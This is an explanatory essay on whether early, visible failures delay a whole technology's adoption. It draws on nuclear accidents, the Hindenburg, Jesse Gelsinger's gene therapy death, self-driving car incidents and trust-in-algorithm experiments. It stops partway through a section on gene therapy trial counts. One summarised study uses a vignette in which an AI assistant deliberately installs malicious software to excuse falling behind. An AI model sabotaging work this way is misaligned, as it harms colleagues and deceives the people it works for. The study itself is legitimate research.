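# Do early, high-profile failures set back the adoption of a whole technology?

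## The claim, and what would count as a setback

Many people believe that an early, widely publicized failure that harms people delays a new technology's adoption by years. On this view, the public turns against the technology, regulators tighten the rules, investors leave, and even firms that had no part in the accident suffer. The usual example is nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986). The extreme example is the airship after the German passenger ship *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey in 1937.

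Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, applied the airship example to his own field in February 2026. He told the Guardian that the Hindenburg fire ended interest in airships everywhere, and that the airship "was a dead technology from that point on". He thought a similar moment was "a real risk for AI". According to Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, Wooldridge sees AI as a very promising technology that has been tested less rigorously than one would like, under commercial pressure he calls "unbearable". He imagines a deadly software update for self-driving cars, or an AI decision that brings down a major company. He also gave a prize lecture at the Royal Society that month. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that he stressed the talk was not a critique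 of AI, and ranked safe and effective deployment among the foremost technological challenges.

Taken literally, his remark about airships means that the fire caused the decline, that the decline affected all airships and not just those filled with hydrogen, and that it never reversed. Aeroplanes were improving fast in 1937, which casts some doubt on whether the fire caused the decline. But most people who use the argument only need to show that a failure delayed a technology by several years.

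Three technologies offer the closest tests.

- Gene therapy treats disease by altering or adding genes in a patient's cells. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial of it in Philadelphia in September 1999, and Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026) still repeats the standard verdict that his death chilled research for nearly a decade.
- Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or alerts about a particular patient. Its publicised failures include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, but the field has had no single disaster on the scale of a famous crash.
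- An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and in October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Both companies took their cars off the road for a time, while their rival Waymo carried on.

### Why people who argue about AI safety care

AI safety work means research, testing and rules that aim to stop AI systems from causing harm, including harm on a very large scale. It takes time and money, and critics say it slows AI down. One reply is that a disaster would slow AI down far more. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a March 2025 article in Just Security addressed to the US government, argues that one large incident could stall AI as accidents stalled nuclear power, and that for a technology this powerful, "breaking things is the surest way to put the brakes on progress."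 To keep America's lead in AI, it recommends light oversight, government testing of advanced models and a central system for reporting incidents.

Other people hope that a failure would do some good. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, expects an AI-driven attack on energy systems by the end of 2027. Hinton expects it to be bad enough to make world leaders take notice but small enough to recover from. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company telling him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

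The reply to the critics and the hope of a useful warning both depend on the premise that a visible failure changes what happens to the technology as a whole. They depend on slightly different forms of it, because governments could pass strict rules after a disaster without use falling at all, and good rules might even bring wary customers back. Still, if failures seldom change much, both arguments are much weaker.

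AI companies are already planning on the assumption that an early, high-profile failure would set back adoption. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms have been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic event. Many insiders told her that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planners also see obstacles to any shutdown, because the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Even a fierce backlash might therefore leave AI use roughly unchanged.

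### Terms

A *visible failure* is a harm of any size that people trace to a technology and that the press reports widely. A single death can qualify, but an error that injures thousands of people does not until someone traces the injuries to the technology.

A *technology class* is all the products and methods that the public, regulators or investors treat as one kind of thing. The grouping depends more on how people see the products than on how they are engineered. A chatbot and the software that steers a car have little in common technically, but Wooldridge supposes, in the example of the deadly car update, that the public would hold the car's failure against "AI".

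*Adoption* is the use of a technology by its intended users, as distinct from research on it. A *setback* is the extra time a technology takes to reach a given level of use, compared with what would have happened without the failure (the *counterfactual*). Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual because they can't observe it.

One of the three cases, gene therapy, fits these definitions poorly. Gelsinger was a volunteer in a safety trial, not a customer or an ordinary patient, and no gene therapy was then on the American market. According to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025), Food and Drug Administration investigators later found that his liver function had been too poor for him to start the trial, and that the team had not told participants that animals had died from higher doses. It is fair to say that the researchers moved too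 soon, but "premature deployment", the usual phrase in arguments about AI, does not describe a safety trial. The phrase fits the Uber car somewhat better, since the company was testing on public streets among people who had not volunteered. It fits Cruise's taxis well, and also decision-support software that hospitals had bought and switched on. For gene therapy, the closest equivalent to a setback in adoption is a delay in the arrival of approved treatments. Inferring a setback from such a delay takes more steps than inferring one from a fall in sales.

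### Four outcomes that people confuse

When people say that a failure "set back" a technology, they may mean a dip in opinion, a pause by one firm, a delay in adopting the whole technology, or abandonment. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Public opinion is the easiest to measure, and it changes a lot. According to Just Security, more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, and nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. But polls record attitudes, and someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts chatbots may well use one the same afternoon. Opinion delays a technology only when it influences someone with the power to buy, fund, license or forbid that technology.

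A complete pause by one firm can leave the wider technology unaffected. California suspended Cruise's permits for its taxi service and for driverless testing, and the company later admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out the dragging of a pedestrian. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) discusses this case alongside others from outside AI, including a clearer example, the diabetes drug Avandia. In 2007 an analysis of past trials linked Avandia to heart trouble, and the Food and Drug Administration added its most serious warning to the label. In the US Medicaid programme, Avandia's share of prescriptions for its family of drugs then fell from 56% to 19% in the Northeast and from 49% to 23% in the Midwest. Doctors blamed Avandia itself and prescribed more of a rival in the same family, pioglitazone.

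Market shares can mislead here, as they do for the 737 MAX, which regulators grounded in 2019 after two crashes. The same work gives Boeing's 737 a 48% share of combined deliveries of the 737 and the competing Airbus A320 family in 2018, 9% in 2020 and 31% in 2024. Airbus never filled the gap, although the shares make it look as if customers moved to Airbus. It delivered 626 of these aircraft in 2018, 446 in 2020 and 602 in 2024, while the combined total fell from 1,206 in 2018 to 867 in 2024. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, and production troubles may explain more, so it would be odd to conclude that the crashes had turned people against the short-haul jet. But a table of shares could not have ruled that out, because shares always add up to 100% however small the market becomes.

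Only a delay to the class is a setback in the sense defined above. Nuclear power is the leading candidate. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) find that the rapid growth in the number of plants slowed dramatically after Chernobyl, especially in democracies. A related working paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to democracies' longer construction delays, which kept older, less safe plants running. A class can thus be delayed for decades while the technology stays in daily use.

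Wooldridge's phrase about a dead technology refers to abandonment, which has to be judged country by country. Germany closed all 17 of its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. But China has about half of the world's reactors whose construction began in 2008 or later, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of possible users have a technology, and the share doubles every year until everyone has it. Now suppose a visible failure at the start freezes use at 1% for two years before the yearly doubling resumes.

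| Year | Share without the failure | Share with the failure | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 1% | 3 |
| 3 | 8% | 2% | 6 |
| 4 | 16% | 4% | 12 |
| 5 | 32% | 8% | 24 |
| 6 | 64% | 16% | 48 |
| 7 | 100% | 32% | 68 |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 36 |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Every later milestone arrives two years late. Use reaches 8% in year 5 instead of year 3, and 64% in year 8 instead of year 6. The gap in share, however, is different in every row. In year 2 it is three points, which a survey could easily miss. It is 68 points in year 7 and gone by year 9. A researcher who looked only at year 2 or only at year 9 would report that the failure had little or no effect.

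The gaps add up to 198 points, equivalent to roughly two years of use by everybody. Nearly nine-tenths of that loss falls in years 5 to 8, long after newspapers have stopped covering the failure. If the technology saves lives, most of the deaths caused by the setback also occur in those years.

The example assumes that growth resumes at its old pace, which may not happen with a real technology. If use doubled every six months after the freeze, because customers had been waiting, it would reach 16% in year 4, as it would have without the failure, so the setback at that level would be zero. If the failure caused no freeze but slowed growth to one doubling every two years, use would reach 2% one year late and 64% six years late. The size of a setback therefore depends on the level of use at which we measure it. If people abandon the technology and it never reaches that level, the setback has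 no upper limit.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Historians cannot observe one column of the table, the share the technology would have had without the failure, but researchers have several ways of estimating it.

The crudest method is to compare the months before a failure with the months after. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) did this for 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. It measured a standardised risk score based on reported incidents, rather than adoption, over six months on either side of each event. The change was −0.68, a drop in risk, for both the Uber death and Uber's decision to suspend testing. The figures match because Uber suspended testing within nine days of the death, so the "after" period includes both events and the method cannot separate their effects.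 None of the results the paper lists individually, including these two, came close to statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

Another simple method is to extend the earlier trend and compare it with what happened. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* cites an estimate by economists that the world built nearly 400 fewer nuclear plants after Chernobyl than projections had implied. That estimate depends on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued.

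We can rely less on that assumption if we also track a comparison group, something similar that had no failure, over the same years. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the comparison group's change from the technology's own. Suppose a therapy goes from 100 trials a year to 110 after a visible failure, while comparable therapies go from 100 to 140. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 10 trials a year, but difference-in-differences gives 10 minus 40, a loss of 30.

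That is right only if the two would have moved in parallel without the failure, and if the failure didn't affect the comparison group, which it often does. Suppose both would have reached 125 trials, but investors moved 15 trials from the damaged therapy to its rivals. The true loss is 15, but the method gives 30, because the move lowers the damaged therapy's count to 110 and raises the rivals' count to 140. If the failure frightens investors away from the rivals too, the estimate is too small.

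Chernobyl poses this problem worldwide, since every country had heard of it. Comparing democracies with other states shows how much *more* the democracies slowed, which is informative about politics, but not the total effect. The groups also differed before the accident. As Makarin and colleagues note, the democracies had the most plants at the time, and a country with many reactors may have less reason to build another.

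Sometimes nothing comparable exists. *Synthetic control* then builds a comparison out of parts. Aradillas Fernandez (2022), in *The Effect of Clinical Trial Deaths on Innovation*, a set of student slides, lays out how this would work for Gelsinger's death. Nothing is quite like gene therapy, so the method takes many other therapies and gives each a weight, choosing the weights so that the blend follows gene therapy's own curve as closely as possible up to 1999. After 1999 the blend stands in for the gene therapy that never had the death. With Y₁ for gene therapy, Y₂, Y₃ and so on for the other therapies, and w for the weights, the estimated effect in year t is

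Y₁(t) − [w₂Y₂(t) + w₃Y₃(t) + …]

The slides propose an index that combines academic papers, media coverage and venture investment, none of which measures adoption. After a scandal, papers and investment plausibly fall while media coverage plausibly rises, so an index that counts coverage as a sign of innovation could hide part of the damage.

Synthetic control also requires a good fit before the event and the assumption that the fit would have continued without it. *Do shared e-scooter services cause traffic accidents?* (2022) shows how fragile that fit can be. The study used a version of the method that allows a constant gap between the real cities and the blend. Losing some of the comparison cities worsened the fit, and where the prediction error doubled, the method could no longer give a reliable estimate. That study had cities in six countries, while anyone who studies gene therapy or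 nuclear power has one technology, one or two famous accidents, and a short list of similar technologies.

### Three traps

Nuclear power may already have been stalling before Chernobyl. Scientific American says the accident damaged the technology's prospects but was not the only reason for its decline. Just Security associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were over 90% less likely to build after Chernobyl than before. If Three Mile Island, or the costs and falling demand of the same years, had already cut construction that far, the industry had much less growth left to lose by the time of Chernobyl. The number of working plants could still rise quickly until 1986 because reactors take many years to build, and most of those opening in the mid-1980s had been decided on in the 1970s. Projecting that rise into the 1990s would overstate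 Chernobyl's effect by counting plants that nobody had ordered as losses from the accident.

The failure may also have been a symptom of the technology's immaturity. Gelsinger died of an immune reaction to the virus that carried the corrected gene. According to Live Science, the field recovered as researchers came to understand such viruses better, and later with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The same weakness could therefore have caused both the death and the slow years that followed. Suppose the lull lasted ten years and safe carriers took eight years to develop. If that work would have taken eight years anyway, the death set the field back by only two. But public and private money dried up after the death, which presumably slowed work on the carriers, so the death may account for some of the eight years too. Separating the two causes requires evidence of whether laboratories lacked funds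 and permission or a method that worked.

The last source of error is that people remember the failures that came before a slump and forget the rest. Gene therapy had more deaths after Gelsinger's. William Haseltine's *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates* lists children who recovered their immune function and then developed leukaemia, and patients who died after very high doses of a newer viral carrier. Haseltine argues that these losses reshaped the field, and that hospitals now stock such treatments because of the safeguards that resulted. He offers no counterfactual either, so his account does not prove that the failures helped. It does show that a field can keep going after several visible failures, which is hard to learn from a list that begins with the *Hindenburg* and Chernobyl. Researchers can avoid this bias by collecting the failures first and only then looking up what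 happened to use. If they found a slump after five of a hundred failures, they would have some idea of the odds, but if they had started from those five slumps, they would have found a failure before every one.

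## How one failure comes to count against a whole technology

People who hear of one accident and then distrust every similar product may be reasoning quite correctly. Suppose an observer knows that a new technology fails either once in 1,000 uses or once in 100, and thinks the two rates equally likely. The technology works nine times and fails on the tenth. A failure is ten times as likely at the worse rate, so it multiplies the odds of the worse rate by ten. Each clean use pushes the odds the other way, but only slightly, because even at the worse rate the technology works 99% of the time. After n clean uses and one failure, the odds of the worse rate are

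10 × (0.99 / 0.999)ⁿ to 1

With one failure and nine clean uses, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of the worse rate. With one failure and 1,000 clean uses, they are about 850 to 1 in favour of the better rate.

| Clean uses before the failure | Chance of the worse rate just before it | Chance just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 9 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 29% | 80% |
| 250 | 9% | 51% |
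| 500 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The failure multiplies the odds by ten in every row. Early failures change the observer's mind more because she has seen so few clean uses by then. It takes about 254 clean uses to cancel out one failure.

A failure does more damage when a technology's supporters have promised more. If they promise one failure in a million uses and critics expect one in a thousand, a single failure multiplies the odds that the critics are right by 1,000.

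This assumes that the failure came from something the whole class shares. If investigators find that one firm skipped a test that its rivals carry out, the failure is evidence about that firm only, and the odds for the class return to roughly even, where they were after nine clean uses. If the observer can't tell, and thinks the fault is equally likely to lie with the firm or the technology, her probability for the worse rate is the average of 48% and 90%, which is 69%, or odds of a little over 2 to 1.

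Accidents often have some causes that apply to the technology more widely and others that are specific to the team involved. Jesse Gelsinger's fatal immune reaction was evidence of a risk in any gene therapy that relied on a similar virus, but the team running his trial made the decision to treat him despite his poor liver function.

The observer also needs to know how many times the technology worked before it failed, but the public seldom does. Newspapers report crashes but not uneventful trips, so a crash on the hundredth trip gets much the same coverage as one on the millionth. Makers also repair faults, so the failure rate people infer from an accident may be out of date by the time they act on it.

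### Accidents as signals

Psychologists who study risk have long known that the number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to how strongly the public will react. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, explain part of this with an idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). An accident has *signal value*, meaning that people react to what it seems to foretell as well as to the harm it did. A train wreck that kills many people may disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public thinks it understands trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor may alarm a whole country, because people take it to mean that the operators don't understand or can't control the hazard, and that worse accidents will follow.

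This is close to right by the arithmetic. Railways have a very long record, so one more wreck barely changes anyone's estimate of their risk, while a new kind of reactor has a short record, like the cases in the top rows of the table. The signal can also concern a different, larger event. A leak that injures nobody may reasonably raise someone's estimate of the chance of a meltdown.

People also start from different estimates of risk. The Los Angeles Times (1994) describes surveys in which Slovic asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, above guns and smoking, while medical and scientific experts ranked it 20th. The newspaper also reports that opinion had been turning against nuclear power throughout the 1970s, and that 63% of Americans opposed it by 1980, the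 year after Three Mile Island. The accident confirmed a fear that was already spreading, so it can't explain all of the opposition in 1980.

Signal value is one part of a longer process that Kasperson and colleagues call the *social amplification of risk*. In the first of its two stages, scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on information about the event, each choosing what to include and emphasise. Heavy coverage, public quarrels between experts, and drama increase the alarm. During the Three Mile Island accident, for instance, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. In the second stage, people act on what they have heard by avoiding the product or place, or by pressing politicians for new rules, and these reactions become news in turn. The effects spread from the victims to the company, then to its industry, and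 sometimes to unrelated technologies. Kasperson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released at Three Mile Island. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, and they suspected that it had also made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering.

The same process can also weaken the public's reaction to a risk. The paper's examples include smoking, radon gas in houses and driving without a seat belt, all of which kill people without causing much public concern. Because the framework covers both strong and weak reactions, it can fit almost any outcome after the event. Its authors called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which accidents would cause an outcry.

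Competitors can suffer from a failure they had no part in. Kasperson and colleagues recount how Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, and ordered it burned because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the cheese celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption, from all producers, fell by over 25%. This figure is better evidence than a poll because it measures what people ate, but it does not separate French losses from Swiss ones or show how long the slump lasted. The customers may have been reasonable, since cheeses made in much the same way may well carry the same bacteria.

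Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), reviewing marketing research in *Algorithmic Transference*, report that a company's scandal spreads to other brands if the company is typical of its category, or if the scandal concerns something typical of the category. For example, trouble with Burger King's hamburger meat can lower people's opinion of Wendy's, a rival hamburger chain. If the same holds for technology, a failure by a market leader harms its rivals more than a failure by an obscure firm.

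### Losing trust in a program that errs

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate formula or computer program. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether seeing a program make mistakes causes this aversion. In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory received application data on real business students and had to forecast how well each had done. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out, another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

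The model's forecasts were more accurate, but people who had seen them were less likely to bet on the model. Betting differed greatly between those who had seen both sets of forecasts and those who had not seen the model's (χ² = 39.94, N = 271). The difference is equivalent to a correlation of 0.38 between seeing the model and rejecting it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The other experiments changed the task or the stakes. In two of them, 410 and 1,036 online participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The correlations were only 0.12 and 0.15, perhaps because the human forecasters' errors were almost twice the model's. In another, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger, and the correlation was 0.23. In the last, all 206 participants were in the group that saw both, and the aversion persisted under three different ways of paying them. Across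 the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both had seen the model do better.

Participants were more forgiving of themselves than of the model. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen it perform. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen their own performance, a difference that could be due to chance.

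Participants in these experiments saw the model make many mistakes, so the results don't prove that people won't forgive a machine a single mistake, though they are often cited as proof of this. In the student task, the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average. The researchers had told participants that the model was sophisticated and that thoughtful analysts had built it, so it was reasonable to think less of it after 15 such forecasts. The participants' mistake was to then choose a human whose forecasts were off by about 27 points. The experiments therefore show people abandoning a mediocre program that had disappointed them, which is quite different from reacting to a rare disaster in a reliable one. They also concern only the program that participants had watched, and don't show whether anyone would have thought worse of a different program.

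The aversion is also easy to weaken. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Longoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which errors reduced people's reliance on a program no more than their reliance on a human, provided the program could learn. But participants in the 2015 experiments seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and his co-authors suggest that aversion may be strongest among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. If so, professionals would be harder to persuade than their clients.

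Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study in which people assumed that AI finds hard what humans find hard, so they read too much into its failures at easy tasks and its successes at hard ones. Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a person is generally incompetent, but an AI can fail the same test and still perform well overall. An error that does little harm on a task people find easy may therefore reduce trust in an AI product more than a serious error on a task they find hard.

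### From one AI system to the next

Longoni and colleagues tested whether people count one program's failure against another program, a question that research on algorithm aversion leaves open. They ran 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants in total. In the first, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care had been cut by the state of Arkansas from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) employed by Kentucky was to make wrong calculations too. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

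That gap is 0.36 of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small to moderate. The team found nearly the same gap in a nationally representative sample, with a different story (0.35), and among people trained or working in computing and other high-tech fields (0.34). In a later experiment, the gap did not depend on participants' scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms. The researchers call the effect *algorithmic transference* and attribute it to people believing that algorithms are much alike. Participants did rate algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, by nearly a full standard deviation.

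If that explanation is right, the effect should disappear when people learn that the algorithms differ. In one experiment, some participants also read that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. These participants gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who had not read this. Their rating was no longer reliably different from the rating of a second person. This is roughly how the observer in the opening example should respond on learning that a fault belongs to one firm.

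A second remedy also worked. When the second algorithm only assisted a human who made the final decision, the rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30. This is weaker evidence about spillover because the remedy changed the system that people were judging, and they may simply have trusted it more.

Every participant in the experiments read about a failure, so the researchers couldn't measure what people would have expected of Kentucky's algorithm without one. Some of the difference between algorithms and people may have existed before anyone read the story. The researchers partly addressed this by telling participants in some experiments that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong in any case, and the difference remained. To settle the question, they would have needed a comparison group that read about no failure.

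*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared chatbots with humans. Participants read about one or the other working as an assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them scolded. In the other version, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to do various immoral things. The first experiment had 720 participants. The second had 684, named the assistant Ezal, and asked about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

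| Group judged | After a neutral act | After sabotage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one bad chatbot clearly lowered people's opinion of chatbots, but one bad human assistant also lowered their opinion of human assistants, and the two effects did not differ reliably (p = 0.07). The double standard appeared only in the second experiment, where one AI's misconduct counted against AIs in general, while one person's misconduct hardly counted against people in general.

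Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group of outsiders, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Everyone has met thousands of humans and already knows that some behave badly, so one more case adds nothing, like a failure after 1,000 clean uses. Few people have comparable experience of AIs. The "double standard" also refers to how much opinions changed, not where they ended up. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less prone to wrongdoing (3.61) than humans in general (4.15).

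In some experiments, people were more lenient towards machines. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which a brand lost less esteem when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did, and other research in which discrimination by an algorithm provoked less outrage. But Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for similar accidents. Separating blame from prediction resolves much of this conflict. Someone may think an algorithm can't be guilty and still expect the next one to make the same mistake. That expectation probably matters more for adoption than blame does.

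Expecting other systems to fail after one does may also be sensible. Two agencies may run copies of the same program, which have the same faults, whereas two clerks in different states are separate people. Longoni and colleagues consider shared programs unlikely in American government, where systems come from various contractors and in-house teams. Shared faults are much more plausible in products that different companies build on a single AI model.

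### Distrust and use

Most of these experiments record opinions, or choices that people made within minutes of reading a story. Dietvorst and his colleagues did observe real choices, but the stakes were small. In the first experiment, the average bonus would have been $1.78 with the model and $1.38 without it. Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements and suggest that later research check whether the effect lasts for weeks or months. Polls also record opinions rather than choices, including the surveys in which AAA, the American motoring association, asks drivers about self-driving cars.

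Longoni and colleagues came closer to measuring use by asking people whether they would apply for public services. In one experiment, 299 people read that a state had got most of its disability benefits wrong. Those who read that an algorithm was responsible thought an algorithm in their own state would probably also err (5.32 out of 7). Yet they leaned towards applying if they needed the money. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), they averaged 3.15, compared with 2.63 among those who read that a person was responsible. Parents who answered the same question about family assistance averaged 3.97, close to the midpoint. For help with consumer complaints, which people can more easily do without, the average was 4.36. The comparison is rough because the three samples differed, but it suggests that people put up with a system they distrust when they need what it provides.

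The expectation of further errors also explained only part of the reluctance, roughly a quarter to a third of the difference between the algorithm and the person in each of these three experiments. The rest presumably reflects other objections to letting a machine decide.

Behaviour can also change more than stated opinion. After watching the model perform, Dietvorst's participants were about equally confident in its forecasts and the human's, yet most of them bet on the human. A survey of their confidence would have suggested indifference and missed most of the people who had turned away from the model.

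What people do after a failure also determines what they learn next. In the opening example, 254 uses without a failure cancel out one failure, and someone who has to keep using the technology will reach that number in time. Someone who gives it up will keep the estimate she had just after the failure, unless she hears how others are getting on. Distrust should therefore last longest where people can easily do without the technology, or where firms, courts or regulators stop everyone from using it.

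## Gene therapy after the death of Jesse Gelsinger

Most gene therapies use viruses, which naturally carry genes into cells. Researchers disable the virus so that it can't multiply, add the gene the patient needs, and call the result a *vector*. The risks depend on the virus. Adenoviruses, a family that includes some cold viruses, deliver genes efficiently but can provoke a severe immune reaction. Retroviruses insert the gene into the cell's own chromosomes, so the cell's descendants inherit it, but the gene may land beside one that can cause cancer. Adeno-associated viruses, or AAVs, provoke little immune response at low doses.

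Gene therapy was only ten years old when Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. In the first human trial, in 1989, doctors put a bacterial gene into immune cells from five people with melanoma to show that it could be done. The first attempt at treatment came a year later, in two children born with a severe immune deficiency. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) counted 918 trials in 24 countries by January 2004, two-thirds of them in the United States. Retroviruses and adenoviruses each carried the gene in about a quarter of the trials, and adeno-associated viruses (AAVs) in 2%.

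### The Pennsylvania trial

Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. Half of babies born with the disorder die within a month, according to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), but he controlled his with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. Researchers at James Wilson's Institute for Human Gene Therapy at the University of Pennsylvania hoped eventually to treat such babies with an adenovirus carrying the missing gene. They first needed to find a safe dose, and they chose adults with mild disease, who could give informed consent.

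Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes what followed. Each of the 18 participants received one of six doses, from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight. On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger became the second person to get the highest dose, 38 trillion particles in all, through the artery that supplies the liver. Earlier participants had had fevers, muscle aches and abnormal blood tests. Gelsinger was confused and jaundiced after about 18 hours. His organs then began to fail, and he died 98 hours after the infusion. The autopsy and later tests pointed to an overwhelming immune reaction to the virus. A report by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, suggested that the dose had saturated the liver and that the virus had then spread to the rest of the body.

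Investigators found that Gelsinger's poor liver function should have ruled him out of the trial. They also found that some earlier participants had suffered liver damage serious enough that the protocol required the team to stop. The team was late in reporting that damage to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and changed the protocol several times without telling the agency. In Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), Wilson replied that Gelsinger's ammonia had been within limits when he enrolled three months earlier, but admitted that the protocol had not made clear when it had to be within those limits.

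The team did not tell participants that monkeys had died after receiving about 15 times as much virus per kilogram as Gelsinger did. At his dose, monkeys had only minor liver trouble, so a volunteer who knew all this could still have thought the trial reasonably safe. But the team also had not told Gelsinger about earlier participants' side effects, and he might have withdrawn if he had known about both.

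Wilson and his family owned 30% of Genovo, and the university owned 3.2%. Wilson had helped to found the company, which held the rights to market his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form disclosed these interests in one sentence, without amounts. Wilson denied that money had affected any clinical decision.

In January 2000 the FDA stopped every clinical trial at the institute, which never ran another. Regulators also put several other trials on hold, but they did not ban the technology. About a quarter of the 372 trials then registered with the NIH used adenoviruses, and the NIH's advisory committee reviewed their safety data and recommended that such work continue, with greater caution.

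### Unreported deaths, and then leukaemia

Gelsinger's death was the first publicly attributed to gene therapy, which is partly why it attracted so much attention. The field's earlier safety record turned out to be much worse than it had looked. After he died, the NIH and the FDA reminded researchers that they had to report serious adverse events, and researchers submitted hundreds of overdue reports. Biopolitical Times' *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger's Death?* (2019) recounts how two Washington Post reporters obtained the total of 691 serious events, only 39 of which researchers had previously reported. In one cancer trial, three of the first six participants had died before the trial stopped in June 1999, three months before Gelsinger's death, and the NIH learned of it only afterwards.

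Some participants were already dying of cancer, and the researchers attributed the deaths to the patients' illnesses, so these figures don't mean that gene therapy injured 691 people. The researchers may often have been right, but outsiders couldn't check. Anyone who had taken the low number of reported problems as evidence of safety now had to discard much of that evidence.

Within about five months, the public therefore learned of a death, broken rules, a financial interest and a widespread failure to report accidents. The effect people attribute to Gelsinger's death came from all of these together. A death in a properly run trial, in a field that reported its accidents, might have done much less damage.

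In 2000, researchers in France reported treating children with SCID-X1, an inherited disease that leaves a child without a working immune system. They took stem cells from each child's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. The treatment worked, but by the end of 2002 two of the ten children had developed a leukaemia-like illness because the virus had inserted itself near a gene called LMO2 and switched it on abnormally. Four of the children eventually developed leukaemia, and one died. Gelsinger had received a different virus with a different fault, so the fixes that might have saved him would not have prevented this death.

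### Testing the "lost decade"

Edelstein and colleagues report that 64 new trials were approved worldwide in 1998 and 113 in 1999, followed by 94, 96 and 76 in the next three years and 53 in 2003. On these figures, annual approvals fell by more than half between 1999 and 2003.

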